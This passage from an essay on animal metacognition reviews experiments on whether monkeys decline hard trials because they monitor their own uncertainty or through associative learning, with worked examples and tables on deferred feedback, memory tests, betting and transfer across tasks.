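But it also means that he was badly calibrated. An animal that knew it was wrong about three-quarters of its answers in bin 13 would do better to switch to the other answer than to decline. This monkey behaved more like someone who thinks a city's north side begins at 9th Street when it begins at 14th, and who hesitates over addresses near 9th but is confidently wrong about 12th. The monkey declined more often the closer a field came to the point where he changed his answer, and in this task closeness to that point predicted his errors poorly.

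Smith and colleagues went further and called the result contrary to all associative interpretations, because they thought any such interpretation predicts that animals decline most where their reinforcement history is poorest. Explanations based on aversion or the gradient of reward do predict this, but response competition does not. In response competition, animals have a weak, constant tendency to decline, and they decline wherever both primary responses are weaker than that tendency. If the strengths of the Sparse and Dense responses cross at bin 9, the uncertainty responses will center there, whatever the animal's accuracy.

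The monkey also received some immediate feedback from which he could have learned those strengths. After his first task, he moved on to new sparse-dense tasks at different absolute densities, where he met difficult trials only under deferred feedback. These new tasks are the most informative part of the experiment, because anything he had learned earlier about a particular density was of little use in them. As he began each one, however, he got brief periods of trial-by-trial feedback on the easiest fields at both ends of the scale. The experimenters probably could not have avoided something like this, since they had no way to explain to a monkey which fields now counted as sparse. But he had therefore learned from immediate feedback what to do at both ends of each scale, and that learning could have generalized toward the middle.

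The other monkey's failure is harder to interpret. That animal may have lacked the ability or found the procedure confusing. Smith and colleagues treat the successful monkey as proof that the ability exists in monkeys. One animal is enough to show that, but not to show how common the ability is.

### Could he have learned from whole blocks?

Smith and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the rearranged feedback left monkeys with no way to associate outcomes with particular stimuli or responses. In their later review of formal models, they wrote only that it made this difficult. The later wording is more accurate because rearranging the outcomes makes it hard to tell which trial earned which outcome, but doesn't change how many rewards and timeouts the block contains. Those totals still depend on what the animal did.

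An animal could use the total by giving every response in a block an equal share of the credit or blame. Blocks with a field from bin 13 would have slightly lower totals on average than blocks with one from bin 6, and the animal could learn from that difference over many blocks. With immediate feedback, the monkey's success rates in the two bins would differ by 0.71 (0.95 − 0.24). In blocks of four trials, if the other three were the same on average, the share of credit would differ by a quarter of that, or about 0.18. Learning would be slow, because the signal is weaker and the other three trials add noise, but still possible.

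Deferring feedback therefore can't by itself rule out this slower kind of learning. But the results for bins 6 and 13 count against it. An animal that learned from block totals should still come to treat bin 13 as the worse of the two, and this monkey didn't. He may have had too few trials to notice such a faint difference, but then block totals can't have taught him where to decline either.

The feedback at the end of each block could have taught the animal that declining is sometimes worthwhile, without teaching him which fields to decline. A block in which he declined a few hard trials would end with fewer timeouts than one in which he answered everything. An explanation based on response competition requires him to have learned only this about the uncertainty response.

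### From pixels to lines and ellipses

All of that monkey's tasks involved pixel density, so he could have carried a general habit about density from one to the next. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, made that explanation less likely by moving people and monkeys between different kinds of tasks. A monkey that had learned to judge sparse and dense fields might next have to judge whether a line was short or long, or whether an ellipse was rounded or flattened. Relying on how much of the screen was lit would have worked for pixel density, but not for some of these tasks.

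The monkeys and the people received feedback only in rearranged summaries at the end of each block, but they still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty response could reflect a higher-level process in which the animal monitors its own decisions, though not necessarily one that involves full self-awareness or consciousness.

The change of task makes it very hard to argue that the monkeys were avoiding stimuli they had learned to dislike. A timeout for misjudging a medium-density field can't make a medium-length line unpleasant. Smith and colleagues, who described the study before it was published, argued more broadly that associations learned in one task would be useless in the next.

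This claim is too strong, because a general tendency to decline would be just as useful with lines as with pixels. Once the monkey had learned to answer "short" to very short lines and "long" to very long ones, that old tendency could be stronger than the tendency to give either answer for the lines in between. Couchman and colleagues more carefully describe their design as removing many of the associative cues that might support transfer.

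### Learning only from the easy trials

In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, the psychologist Mike Le Pelley (2012) showed that a simple associative model of reinforcement learning accounts for the main findings of Couchman and colleagues, and for several others that researchers had thought such models could not explain. The model records how well each response to each stimulus has been rewarded, updates that record over trials, and uses it to guide later choices. Le Pelley also described the control more narrowly than Smith's group usually did, saying that the monkeys experienced *the most difficult trials* only under deferred feedback.

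A small worked example, which is not Le Pelley's own simulation, shows how this kind of learning could produce uncertainty responses to stimuli whose outcomes the animal never found out. It uses the same invented animal as the flat-line example, with easy stimuli at ±2 and hard ones at ±0.5.

At first the animal sees only the easy stimuli and gets immediate feedback. A correct answer is worth 1, an error costs 3, and declining is worth 0. The animal doesn't know the task yet, so it tries both responses. After each outcome it updates the value it has learned for that response to that stimulus:

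new value = old value + 0.2 × (outcome − old value).

Starting from 0, the value of answering High at +2 rises to 0.2 after one reward, 0.36 after two and 0.99 after twenty. The value of answering Low there falls to −0.6 after one error and eventually settles near −3. At −2, the two responses are reversed.

Next the animal meets a percept that it has had no training on. It treats the percept as partly like each of the two stimuli it knows, and it borrows a fraction of what it learned about them. The fraction is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the percept and the known stimulus. A percept of 0.5 lies 1.5 from the easy High stimulus and 2.5 from the easy Low one, so answering High seems to be worth

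1 × e^(−1.5) − 3 × e^(−2.5) = 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.02 (computed before rounding).

The animal expects a small loss from answering High and a much larger one from answering Low. Declining is worth 0, so the animal declines.

| Percept | Learned value of High | Learned value of Low | Value of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | −2.98 | 0 | High |
| 1 | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0 | High |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.59 | 0 | Decline |
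| 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0 | Decline |

The hard stimuli appear for the first time under deferred feedback, and the animal learns nothing from the block summaries. It declines whenever its percept falls within about 0.55 of the boundary. With the same perceptual noise as before, it declines 37 percent of the hard trials and 7 percent of the easy ones. It gets 77 percent of the hard trials right when it chooses to answer and 69 percent when it has to answer. So the animal declines selectively from the first hard trial, even though declining has never earned it anything and no outcome has ever followed a hard stimulus.

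The result in this example depends mostly on how heavily errors weigh against rewards and how far learning spreads. If the penalty for an error were only 1, the animal would never gain by declining, and if the fraction of learning that spread fell off half as fast with distance, it would decline 67 percent of the hard trials. The learning rate of 0.2 hardly affects the outcome once the values have settled, but it matters if training is short, because after a single error the penalty would be −0.6, too small to make the animal decline at all.

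The example applies less well to the 2006 monkey. He had only brief feedback at the start of each new task, on fields so clear that he may have made few mistakes, so penalties might have taught him very little. But he could have brought a tendency to decline trials from earlier training, and then he would have needed only rewards at the two ends of the new scale.

The example can also fit his misplaced boundary. If what he learned about dense fields spread further along the scale than what he learned about sparse ones, the two tendencies would cross closer to the sparse end, and his uncertainty responses would center there. But this added assumption is chosen to fit the result, so it shows only that the model is compatible with the boundary.

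An experimenter could check whether animals learn in this way by changing the penalties between the two stages. Suppose errors brought mild timeouts in the easy training and long ones in the later deferred blocks. The animal in the example would go on answering nearly everything, because its values come from the easy training. An animal that judged its chance of being right and weighed it against the current stakes would decline more once it had experienced the long timeouts. Learning from block totals could also raise the general tendency to decline, so the first few blocks after the change would be the most informative.

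### The argument from 2012 to 2014

According to Le Pelley, Couchman and colleagues had claimed that their results ruled out low-level associative learning and required a metacognitive explanation. If a simple learning model reproduces the results, they don't require that explanation. Le Pelley provided such a model, which was enough to answer the claim, although it doesn't show that the monkeys learned as the model does.

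By then much of the field had moved the other way. Smith and colleagues note that even Carruthers, who doubts that these animals represent their own mental states, had concluded with Ritchie in 2012 that conditioned responses to stimuli alone could not explain the whole body of work. In *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Couchman and Beran (2012) asked how firmly researchers should insist on low-level explanations and how much evidence they should demand before crediting animals with metacognition.

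The two sides debated each other directly in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology* in 2014. In the main article, Smith and colleagues argued that associative descriptions fail to cover important phenomena and that the focus on abstract mathematical models creates serious problems of interpretation. Le Pelley responded with a commentary, *Primate Polemic*. *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies* (Smith, Couchman and Beran, 2014) replied to the commentators and identified Le Pelley's definition of associative learning as the crux of his argument.

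Much of this dispute depends on how "associative learning" is defined. Suppose it means that an outcome strengthens or weakens the response just before it, for that stimulus and others very like it. Then the deferred-feedback experiments come close to ruling it out as the reason the monkeys declined hard trials, because no outcome came right after the response. If the term also covers what an animal learns from easy stimuli and extends to hard ones, the experiments do not rule it out. They also do not rule out a general tendency to decline that the animal learned in earlier training or from block totals.

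Smith's group could object that the wider definition makes the associative account too flexible, much as they had objected to calling every relation or memory a stimulus. The objection has some merit, because a model that can use any earlier training, generalize it as far as the data require and add a general tendency to decline will be hard to refute. But generalization from familiar to unfamiliar stimuli is an ordinary part of learning, so it would be unreasonable to exclude it just because this control doesn't block it.

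In *Metacognition as discrimination* (2014), Benjamin Basile and Robert Hampton agreed with much of the criticism of associative models but doubted that the alternative from Smith's group would help specify the mechanisms involved. Saying that a monkey makes a higher-level decision about uncertainty doesn't identify the information the decision uses. They proposed instead to treat metacognition as a discrimination problem and study it with the methods of psychophysics, which measures how responses change as a stimulus changes. A monkey that declines trials selectively is distinguishing one kind of trial from another, and experimenters can vary the possible cues to find out which one it uses.

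Their approach also makes it easier to accept a point that Smith and colleagues themselves raised in 2009. Outside the laboratory, errors and penalties are among the main ways animals and people find out what they are bad at. Smith and colleagues called it somewhat artificial to separate uncertainty from reinforcement completely, and thought researchers should eventually study what animals learn from their mistakes. A monkey might learn from timeouts what to do when it feels unsure, and the feeling would be no less real. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the monkey learned about an internal signal or about something on the screen.

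Deferring feedback can't rule out reinforcement when the difficulty of a trial depends on where its stimulus falls on a visible scale, because what an animal learns from the easy trials can spread along that scale to the hard ones. A field of medium density looks somewhat like both a sparse field and a dense one, and a line of medium length looks somewhat like both a short line and a long one.

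## Do memory tests show that animals respond to an internal state?

In a memory test, the difficulty of a trial need not depend on anything the animal can see. Many experiments use delayed matching to sample, in which the animal sees a picture (the sample), waits through a delay, and then must pick it out from several pictures. If a session reuses the same few pictures, each can be the correct choice equally often and a foil, or wrong choice, the rest of the time. A monkey might remember a picture of a bicycle on one trial and forget it on the next, with the same pictures on the screen both times. No picture is harder than the others, so the monkey can't learn to avoid the hard ones.

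Animals forget more over longer delays, so the length of the delay still partly predicts whether an animal will answer correctly. Experimenters therefore need to check whether, among trials with the same delay, the animal declines the ones it is more likely to get wrong.

### Polygons from the middle of a list

In 1998, Smith's group tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys, Abel and Baker. On each trial, a monkey saw four random polygons, one after another, and then a single polygon that might or might not have been in the list. The monkey could respond that the polygon had been in the list, respond that it had not, or decline the trial. People and animals usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. These monkeys did too, and they declined more often when the polygon came from the middle.

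Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, explains why a visible cue is unlikely to have made the monkeys decline the middle items. The experimenters assigned 101 polygons to list positions at random, so no shape was associated with the middle of the list. Nothing on the screen at the test showed where in the list a polygon had appeared. The monkeys' choice to decline those items therefore had to depend on how well they remembered them.

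But familiarity could play the same role here that density played in the sparse-dense task. A polygon from the end of the list feels very familiar, so the tendency to respond "there" is strong. One that was never in the list feels unfamiliar, which favors "not there". A half-remembered polygon from the middle produces only weak tendencies to give either answer, so a constant tendency to decline can be stronger than both. The monkeys also had reasons to keep this tendency moderate. According to Crystal and Foote, declining sometimes brought a hint or revealed the correct response, but declining too often brought a timeout.

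Both monkeys declined most often when the polygon had not been in the list. Abel often got those trials wrong, so he had good reason to decline them, but Baker usually got them right, which makes his choice to decline puzzling. Hampton suggested checking whether Baker was slow to respond "not there" even when he was correct, in which case he may have been reacting to his own slowness. Response competition could also explain it. Baker's tendency to respond "not there" could have been strong enough to beat "there" nearly every time, yet too weak to beat the uncertainty response.

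### Four kinds of cue

Hampton's review identifies four classes of cues that could lead an animal to decline a trial. One class, environmental cues, includes the pitch of a tone, the similarity of two pictures, the length of a delay and a distracting noise. An experimenter can test for these cues by changing the stimuli and seeing whether the animal still declines the hard trials immediately, without new training.

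The animal's own behavior is another possible cue. Monkeys often look back and forth between the options when they don't know the answer, and they tend to be slower when they are about to make an error. A monkey could learn to decline after hesitating for a while. Hampton doesn't think the hesitation has to come from a feeling of uncertainty, since an animal with no answer ready will be slow to give one. Natua's wavering would fit this description.

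Response competition can also arise without any learning about hesitation. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes how this works when the options to answer and to decline are available together. A strong memory leads to a quick answer, which ends the trial, while a weak memory slows the answer and leaves more time for the monkey to decline. Hampton compares this with a rat that knows where the food is in a maze. The rat goes straight there and explores little along the way, but no one would infer from this that it had assessed its own knowledge.

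Hampton's last class is introspection, in which the animal responds to a private state such as the weakness of a memory. He illustrates this with two questions a psychologist might be asked. If a friend asks whether she can answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, he can probably judge this as well as she can, because he knows her profession. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of a certain book, she has to try to recall it, and she can judge better than anyone else whether she remembers it. There is no direct test for introspection in animals, so Hampton would infer it only after excluding the other explanations.

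Most designs exclude some of these explanations but not others. In one task, for example, a monkey could look down several opaque tubes before reaching into one for hidden food. Monkeys looked more often when they hadn't seen which tube the experimenter had baited. They had little chance to learn cues for when to look, but a monkey that knew the location might have reached for the food too quickly to look first.

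Offering better food can test whether an urge to grab it keeps animals from looking, because better food should strengthen the urge and reduce the looking. Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques did not show this pattern, and that in one study apes looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better. They still advise caution, because an ape may enjoy looking at a treat.

In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer a question and then bet either many or few video tokens on having been right, before they learned the outcome. Because the bet came after the answer, the two responses couldn't compete. But slow answers went with both errors and small bets, so the monkeys could have been basing their bets on how long they had just taken to answer.

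### Choosing before the test appears

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw its answer options, which makes the choice a prospective judgment. Each day, the monkeys worked with a set of four clip-art images. On each trial, a monkey saw one of them as the sample and waited through a delay. On two-thirds of trials it could then take the test or decline it, and on the other third it had to take it. Picking the sample earned a peanut, and picking another image earned nothing. Declining always earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than a peanut.

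These rewards gave the monkeys a reason to decline the test when they had forgotten the sample. If a peanut is worth 1, an error 0 and a pellet o, the payoff rule is to take the test only if the probability of choosing correctly, p, is greater than o. A monkey that has forgotten the sample has a one-in-four chance of picking it from the day's images, so it should decline if a pellet is worth more than a quarter of a peanut.

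The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Crystal and Foote reproduce the results of one monkey at delays from 12.5 to 200 seconds. As the delay grew, this monkey declined more tests and its accuracy fell, especially on forced tests, so the advantage on chosen tests was largest at the longest delays.

A hypothetical example shows why this comparison of chosen and forced tests is more informative here than a rise in how often the animal declines. Suppose a monkey either remembers the sample after the delay or has completely forgotten it. It always picks the right image if it remembers and guesses if it has forgotten. It declines 10 percent of tests when it remembers and 80 percent when it has forgotten.

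| Trials | Memory survives | Declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 80% | 24% | 85% | 96% |
| Long delay | 40% | 52% | 55% | 81% |
| No sample | 0% | 80% | no correct answer | no correct answer |

A monkey that only timed the delay could decline just as often, but like the earlier animal that relied on a light, it would be no more accurate on the tests it chose than on tests it had to take at the same delay. If a monkey is more accurate on chosen tests when the delay is the same, it is using something more closely related to its memory than elapsed time.

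Hampton also ran trials with no sample, so the monkeys had nothing to remember when they reached the usual choice after the delay. They overwhelmingly declined the test. These trials let Hampton control whether the monkeys had a memory, whereas on ordinary trials an experimenter can only infer forgetting from errors. On their own, the no-sample trials would be weaker evidence, because a missing sample is also strange, and a monkey might decline a test whenever something strange happens. But that wouldn't explain why, on ordinary trials, the monkeys declined the tests they were likely to fail.

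Because the monkeys chose before they saw the test, they could not react to their own hesitation over its images. Hampton acknowledges that a monkey might still alternate between attentive and inattentive states, recognize them from its posture or general arousal, and decline the test when inattentive. This would explain the no-sample trials only if the appearance of a sample triggered the attentive state, which is possible but makes the explanation less simple.

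Hampton's assessment of the main designs runs as follows. He considered introspection possible in all of them.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | The animal's own behavior | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones, 1995 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and pixel density, 1997 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and polygon lists, 1998 | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
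| Monkeys and hidden food, 2004 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats and noise durations, 2007 | Possible | Unlikely | Excluded |
| Monkeys betting after an answer, 2007 | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test, 2001 | Excluded | Unlikely | Excluded |

The rats had already heard the noise when they chose, and the experimenters never tried new durations, whereas Hampton's monkeys saw new images every day. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) reported that six monkeys were more accurate when they could decline memory tests, and that the behavior carried over to three new conditions. This makes it unlikely that Hampton's 2001 result depended on a few unusual animals.

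A prospective choice also narrows down which memory the monkey uses. Brown, Basile and colleagues distinguish between working memory, which holds the sample during the delay, and the familiarity of the images that appear at the test. A monkey that sees the test before choosing can use both, while one that chooses earlier has to rely mainly on working memory. As Hampton (2019) points out, the presence or absence of a memory is one of the few things left to monitor during the delay. He also reports that monkeys gain more from declining when they can see the test, so the prospective design produces a smaller effect but makes its cause clearer.

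### A second look at the answer

Benjamin Basile and four colleagues, including Hampton, compared the remaining explanations directly in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (2015). In their computer version of the hidden-food task, monkeys saw the answer to a memory test and later chose whether to take the test immediately or see the answer again first. The hypotheses differ on why a monkey would choose to see the answer again.

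| Hypothesis | Why the monkey would ask for a second look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cue | It has noticed its own hesitation or some similar behavior | No support |
| Rote learning | It has learned to look on certain kinds of trial | No support |
| Violated expectation | Something it expected to see did not happen | No support |
| Response competition | It has no strong urge to answer | No support |
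| General search | It keeps looking around until it sees the answer | No support |
| Posture | It has lost the bodily orientation that stored the answer | No support |
| Memory monitoring | Its memory of the answer is weak | Repeated support |

The posture hypothesis comes from some of the earliest research on animal memory. Hampton recalls that Hunter's animals had to remember which of several doors had food behind it, and that some succeeded by keeping their bodies turned toward the correct door during the delay. Their posture preserved the location, so they did not need a mental record of it. Such an animal might look for more information whenever it lost that posture.

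Basile and colleagues varied how well the monkeys could remember the answer, and also used the natural variation in memory from trial to trial. In both cases, the monkeys asked for a second look when their memory was poor. The natural variation is particularly hard to explain by rote learning, violated expectations or general search. These hypotheses can explain why a monkey behaves differently depending on whether it has seen the answer, but not why it would ask for help on one trial and not on another that looked the same. Response competition is hard to apply for a different reason. The monkey was choosing between going to the test and seeing the answer again, and neither choice was itself an answer to the test.

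Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, recommends this kind of research. Crystal remains skeptical about animal metacognition, but considers it more productive to test specific alternatives than to look for flaws in particular models or declare a consensus. The failure to support six alternatives does not prove that monkeys introspect, because there may be others that no one has thought of. Basile and colleagues concluded that monkeys can use memory strength as a cue for seeking information, which they considered consistent with introspection.

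Monkeys also responded to weak memory in two different ways. Brown and colleagues gave monkeys a matching task in which they could decline tests in one experiment and see the sample again in another. The monkeys used both options when their memory was poor and improved their accuracy with each. Declining avoids the question, whereas looking again helps to answer it, so if a single state guided both actions, it did more than trigger a habit of escaping from difficulty. However, the monkeys could have learned separately from experience when each action was useful. The evidence would be stronger if they had transferred from one action to the other without being taught what each button did.

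### When confidence is wrong

Basile and colleagues also found limited evidence that monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to mind. This kind of ease, which psychologists call fluency, misleads people about their own knowledge. In *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys* (2017), Stephen Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon tested whether it also misleads monkeys. They varied how easy the pictures in a matching task were to see, and the monkeys bet on their own accuracy either before or after each test. The monkeys' bets changed with the visibility of the pictures even when their accuracy did not.

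Accurate confidence doesn't show what an animal is responding to. In ordinary matching tests, memory strength, response speed, the length of the delay and the clarity of the pictures may all predict success, and a monkey that used any of them would bet more on the tests it was going to pass.

Ferrigno and colleagues separated one of these cues from accuracy. Suppose a monkey is right on 75 percent of trials whether the pictures are clear or faint, but makes the large bet on 70 percent of the clear trials and 50 percent of the faint ones. Accuracy can't explain the 20-point difference, so something about the clear pictures must have made the monkey choose the large bet more often. Similarly, the uncertainty responses of the monkey with deferred feedback followed his own boundary rather than his errors.

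The illusion is also difficult to explain by the outcomes of the bets. If the monkey is equally accurate with clear and faint pictures, a large bet earns the same reward on average with both, so learning from those outcomes should gradually remove the difference in betting. But the monkey might have learned elsewhere that it does better when it can see well, which is usually true, and applied that where it no longer held. A simpler possibility is that clear pictures attract monkeys and make them respond more eagerly, including when they bet.

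The experiment suggests that the monkeys formed their confidence from cues, at least one of which was not the memory itself, so it doesn't show that they introspected. Subias and colleagues similarly conclude that a monkey can know an answer but act as though it doesn't, or not know it but act as though it does. The evidence is still thin, and Beran and Friedlein note in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency* that researchers have done very little testing of fluency and metacognition in animals.

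According to Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans*, human research shows that people, too, often judge their confidence without direct access to the memory in question. This weakens a common inference in the animal literature, that a monkey's confidence differs in kind from a person's if the monkey used an indirect cue. Finding that a monkey used such a cue does rule out direct access to memory as the whole explanation.

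### Is a fading memory just another stimulus?

Crystal and Foote accept the results of the memory tests but dispute the interpretation. In their account, a sample leaves a memory trace that fades during the delay. The tendency to respond from memory fades with it, while the tendency to decline stays constant, so the monkey declines once the trace is weak enough. This is the same explanation as for the pixel-density task, with time since the sample in place of pixel density.

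They explain the no-sample trials in the same way. When Hampton left out the sample, the most recent one came from the previous trial, so its trace had a long time to fade and would have been too weak to compete with the tendency to decline. Crystal says that Le Pelley's learning model can also reproduce Hampton's results.

To explain the advantage on chosen tests, the account must also assume that the strength of the trace varies between trials with the same delay. Suppose the trace starts at 1 and halves every 50 seconds, and the tendency to decline has a strength of 0.2. The trace reaches 0.2 after about 116 seconds. If it always faded this way, a monkey would take every test before that time and decline every test after it, so choosing could not improve its accuracy at any one delay. The assumption that the trace varies is reasonable, since a monkey will attend to some samples better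 than others, but it means that the delay alone doesn't control the choice.

A more serious difficulty for the associative explanation is that the tendency to decline competed with something different in Hampton's experiment. In the sparse-dense task, it competed with the tendencies to answer "sparse" or "dense", which were weak in the middle of the scale. Hampton's monkeys had to choose before the test images appeared, so their alternative to declining was to take the test. Training on matching doesn't by itself explain why taking the test should become less attractive as the memory fades.

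One possible reason is that the monkey had practiced a sequence in which it saw the sample, chose the test and then picked the image. A faint memory of the sample might trigger this sequence less strongly than a vivid one, leaving the monkey free to decline the test. Taking the test and declining it would then compete as responses, without the monkey judging its chance of success. Hampton's design prevents declining from competing directly with the answers, but it is less clear that it prevents this earlier competition.

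A more natural explanation is that the monkey had learned that taking the test brings a reward when the memory is strong and seldom does when it is weak. Memory strength would then be an internal stimulus that the monkey had learned to respond to, as it might to a light or a tone. Associative learning could teach this, so the memory tests exclude only associative explanations in which the animal has learned about visible stimuli alone.

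Hampton could accept nearly all of this. In the 2009 review, he sees no reason why a private assessment of memory and an external light should control behavior by different rules.

The two sides still disagree about whether declining a test based on memory should count as metacognition. Crystal and Foote point out that all representations are internal. A monkey uses its memory of the sample to pick the matching image, and no one considers that metacognition, so showing that declining also depends on that memory isn't enough. They want evidence of a second representation, about the memory itself. Hampton's results don't provide this, because a weak memory could lead the monkey to decline even if the monkey doesn't represent that memory as weak.

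But Crystal and Foote also concede more in their reply than was needed to explain the tone and density tasks associatively. On their account, the monkey declines the test because of a state that no one else can observe, that varies between trials with the same delay, and that predicts whether the monkey will be right.

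## Does the behavior carry over to new tasks, new stakes and other species?

A monkey that declines a memory test when its memory is weak may have learned what to do only in that test, for those rewards. Experimenters can check by changing the task or the rewards. If the monkey has stored a value for each response to each stimulus, those values won't help with new stimuli and will be wrong once the rewards change. If it can estimate its chance of being right, then from the first trial it can use that estimate in a new task and weigh it against new rewards.

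Suppose an animal gets a certain stimulus right 70 percent of the time. A correct answer earns 1, an error loses 1, and declining earns 0. Answering then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the animal should answer. If the penalty for an error rises to 4, the average falls to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and the animal should decline. An animal that could estimate its 70 percent chance, and had noticed the new penalty, would start declining at once, whereas one that had only stored the value 0.4 would keep answering until new outcomes pushed that value below 0.

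This second animal would soon catch up. It needs about three more encounters with the stimulus on average if each outcome moves the stored value a fifth of the way toward what just happened, as in the earlier learning example, and about 30 if each outcome moves it only a fiftieth of the way. Averaging over weeks of testing would hide the difference between the two animals, so the first trials or sessions after a change are the most informative.

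### Betting on a new kind of answer

Kornell, Son and Terrace moved monkeys to new tasks in their 2007 betting experiments. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes the memory version. A monkey saw six pictures, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the one it had seen before. It then chose between two icons, one for a large bet and one for a small bet. A large bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a small bet always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food. A large bet therefore earns more on average when the chance of being right is above (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 67 percent.

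The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual tasks. They made the large bet more often after correct answers than after errors. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) reported in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, the working paper for this study, that the monkeys transferred the skill immediately to a new perceptual task and to a test of working memory.

Learning which bet earned the most after each visual display would not have helped a monkey when the memory test began. Response competition doesn't apply to bets made after the answer, so the remaining explanation is a cue that all the tasks share. That cue could be a sense of confidence, but it could also be response time, since a monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could have applied the same rule to pictures it had to remember.

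Beran recalls that Jozefowiez and colleagues accepted in 2009 that this task might challenge their behavioral economic model, in which an animal chooses whichever response has brought the most reward for a given percept. They added that even if the model failed, the case for metacognition would be no stronger. That is right if another simple model can replace it, as one based on response time might. But the behavioral economic model was one of the main reasons for doubting the earlier results, so it matters if the model doesn't extend to this task.

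Kornell and his colleagues also found that monkeys could learn to request hints on problems they would otherwise have to solve by trial and error. Betting low and asking for a hint both make sense when a monkey is unsure, but they have different consequences. However, the monkeys had to learn to use the hints, so the result doesn't show that they transferred anything from betting to hint-seeking.

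### One uncertainty response in six tasks

In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) followed a single uncertainty response through a longer series of changes. Brown, Templer and Hampton published work from this series in 2017.

Twelve male rhesus macaques began with a size task, in which they had to find a target circle among three identical distracters. At the hardest of five difficulty levels, the distracters were the same size as the target, so a monkey could only guess, with a one-in-four chance of success. A correct answer earned two pellets, an error brought a timeout, and declining always earned one pellet. Even without the timeouts, a monkey should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent, which includes every trial at the hardest level.

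Eight of the 12 monkeys learned to decline hard trials much more often than easy ones. The other four never did, and Brown dropped them from the later experiments. The eight were more accurate overall on tests they chose to take than on forced ones, but only because they took fewer hard ones. At any one level of difficulty, they did no better when they had chosen the test. They may therefore have learned simply to decline when the circles looked nearly the same size.

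Brown then gave the monkeys a series of new tasks. They practiced each one without the uncertainty response until they were reliably right on the easiest trials. The table covers only the first session in which they could use the response to decline trials. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call values below .05 significant.

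| New task | Monkeys | Declining varied with difficulty | Hardest and easiest levels differed | Chosen and forced accuracy differed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | p = .08 | p = .13 | p = .09 |
| Arc length | 7 | p = .06 | p < .05 | p = .22 |
| Rotation | 7 | p < .05 | p < .05 | p < .05 |
| Memory, choice shown with the test | 7 | p < .01 | p < .01 | p = .06 |
| Memory, choice shown before the test | 6 | p < .01 | p = .06 | p = .12 |

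The first transfer, from size to brightness, mostly failed. The monkeys declined 69 percent of the brightness trials that offered the option, compared with 40 percent in the size task, and two declined every such brightness trial. Transfer improved in the arc-length task and was clear by the rotation task. The monkeys then transferred the decline response to a memory test that, like Hampton's, reused a set of four pictures.

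Brown suggests that the monkeys may have become more skilled with practice, come to give the uncertainty response a broader meaning, or become less surprised when it appeared in a new task. Brown also suggests that they may have relied at first on an obvious visible cue, which fits the size task well. If the monkeys had linked the response to a general feeling of uncertainty from the start, they should have done better with brightness. They may instead have learned it as a response to similar-looking circles, and discovered only over several tasks that it was useful elsewhere.

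The later successes also have an associative explanation, because the monkeys had practiced every new task with immediate feedback. Attempting an impossible rotation trial had earned them two pellets about a quarter of the time, or half a pellet on average, while declining had always earned one. A monkey that had learned both values could compare them as soon as the uncertainty response appeared, without estimating its chance of success on that trial. In the memory task, it could likewise have learned that attempts after long delays earned little. The table doesn't rule this out, because it pools all the delays when comparing accuracy on chosen and forced trials.

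But a monkey comparing stored values should also have succeeded in the brightness task, since it had the same kind of practice for it. Neither explanation easily accounts for the early failure, and novelty could have disrupted a monkey whether it was monitoring its uncertainty or comparing stored values.

The last memory test rules out the most alternative explanations because the monkeys chose before the test pictures appeared, as in Hampton's 2001 experiment. Its results were weaker than those of the previous memory test. Brown notes that the monkeys had less practice choosing at that point and could no longer use the familiarity of the test pictures. With only six monkeys, a real but modest effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

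If one general signal guided these choices, a monkey that was good at judging its perception should also be good at judging its memory. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* compared the two abilities in four macaques, over 20 days of testing for each. It measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after allowing for the animal's skill at the task. The monkeys' daily accuracy in the two kinds of task correlated at 0.27, but their metacognitive efficiency correlated at 0.11, which was not reliably different from zero.

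This is weak evidence against a single general signal. If we treat the 80 daily pairs of scores as independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.3, a range that includes the correlation for accuracy. Monkeys could also have learned one general policy of declining when unsure and applied it to separate signals, such as memory strength in one task and how clear a difference is in another. They would then transfer the response between tasks even if they judged one signal more accurately than the other.

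### When the stakes change

Opt-out experiments usually keep the same payoffs for thousands of trials, so an animal has ample time to form a fixed habit. *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task* describes an experiment that varied both the payoffs and the chance of success. An ape could take a safe reward or look for another reward hidden under one of several cups. It had seen where that reward was hidden on only some trials.

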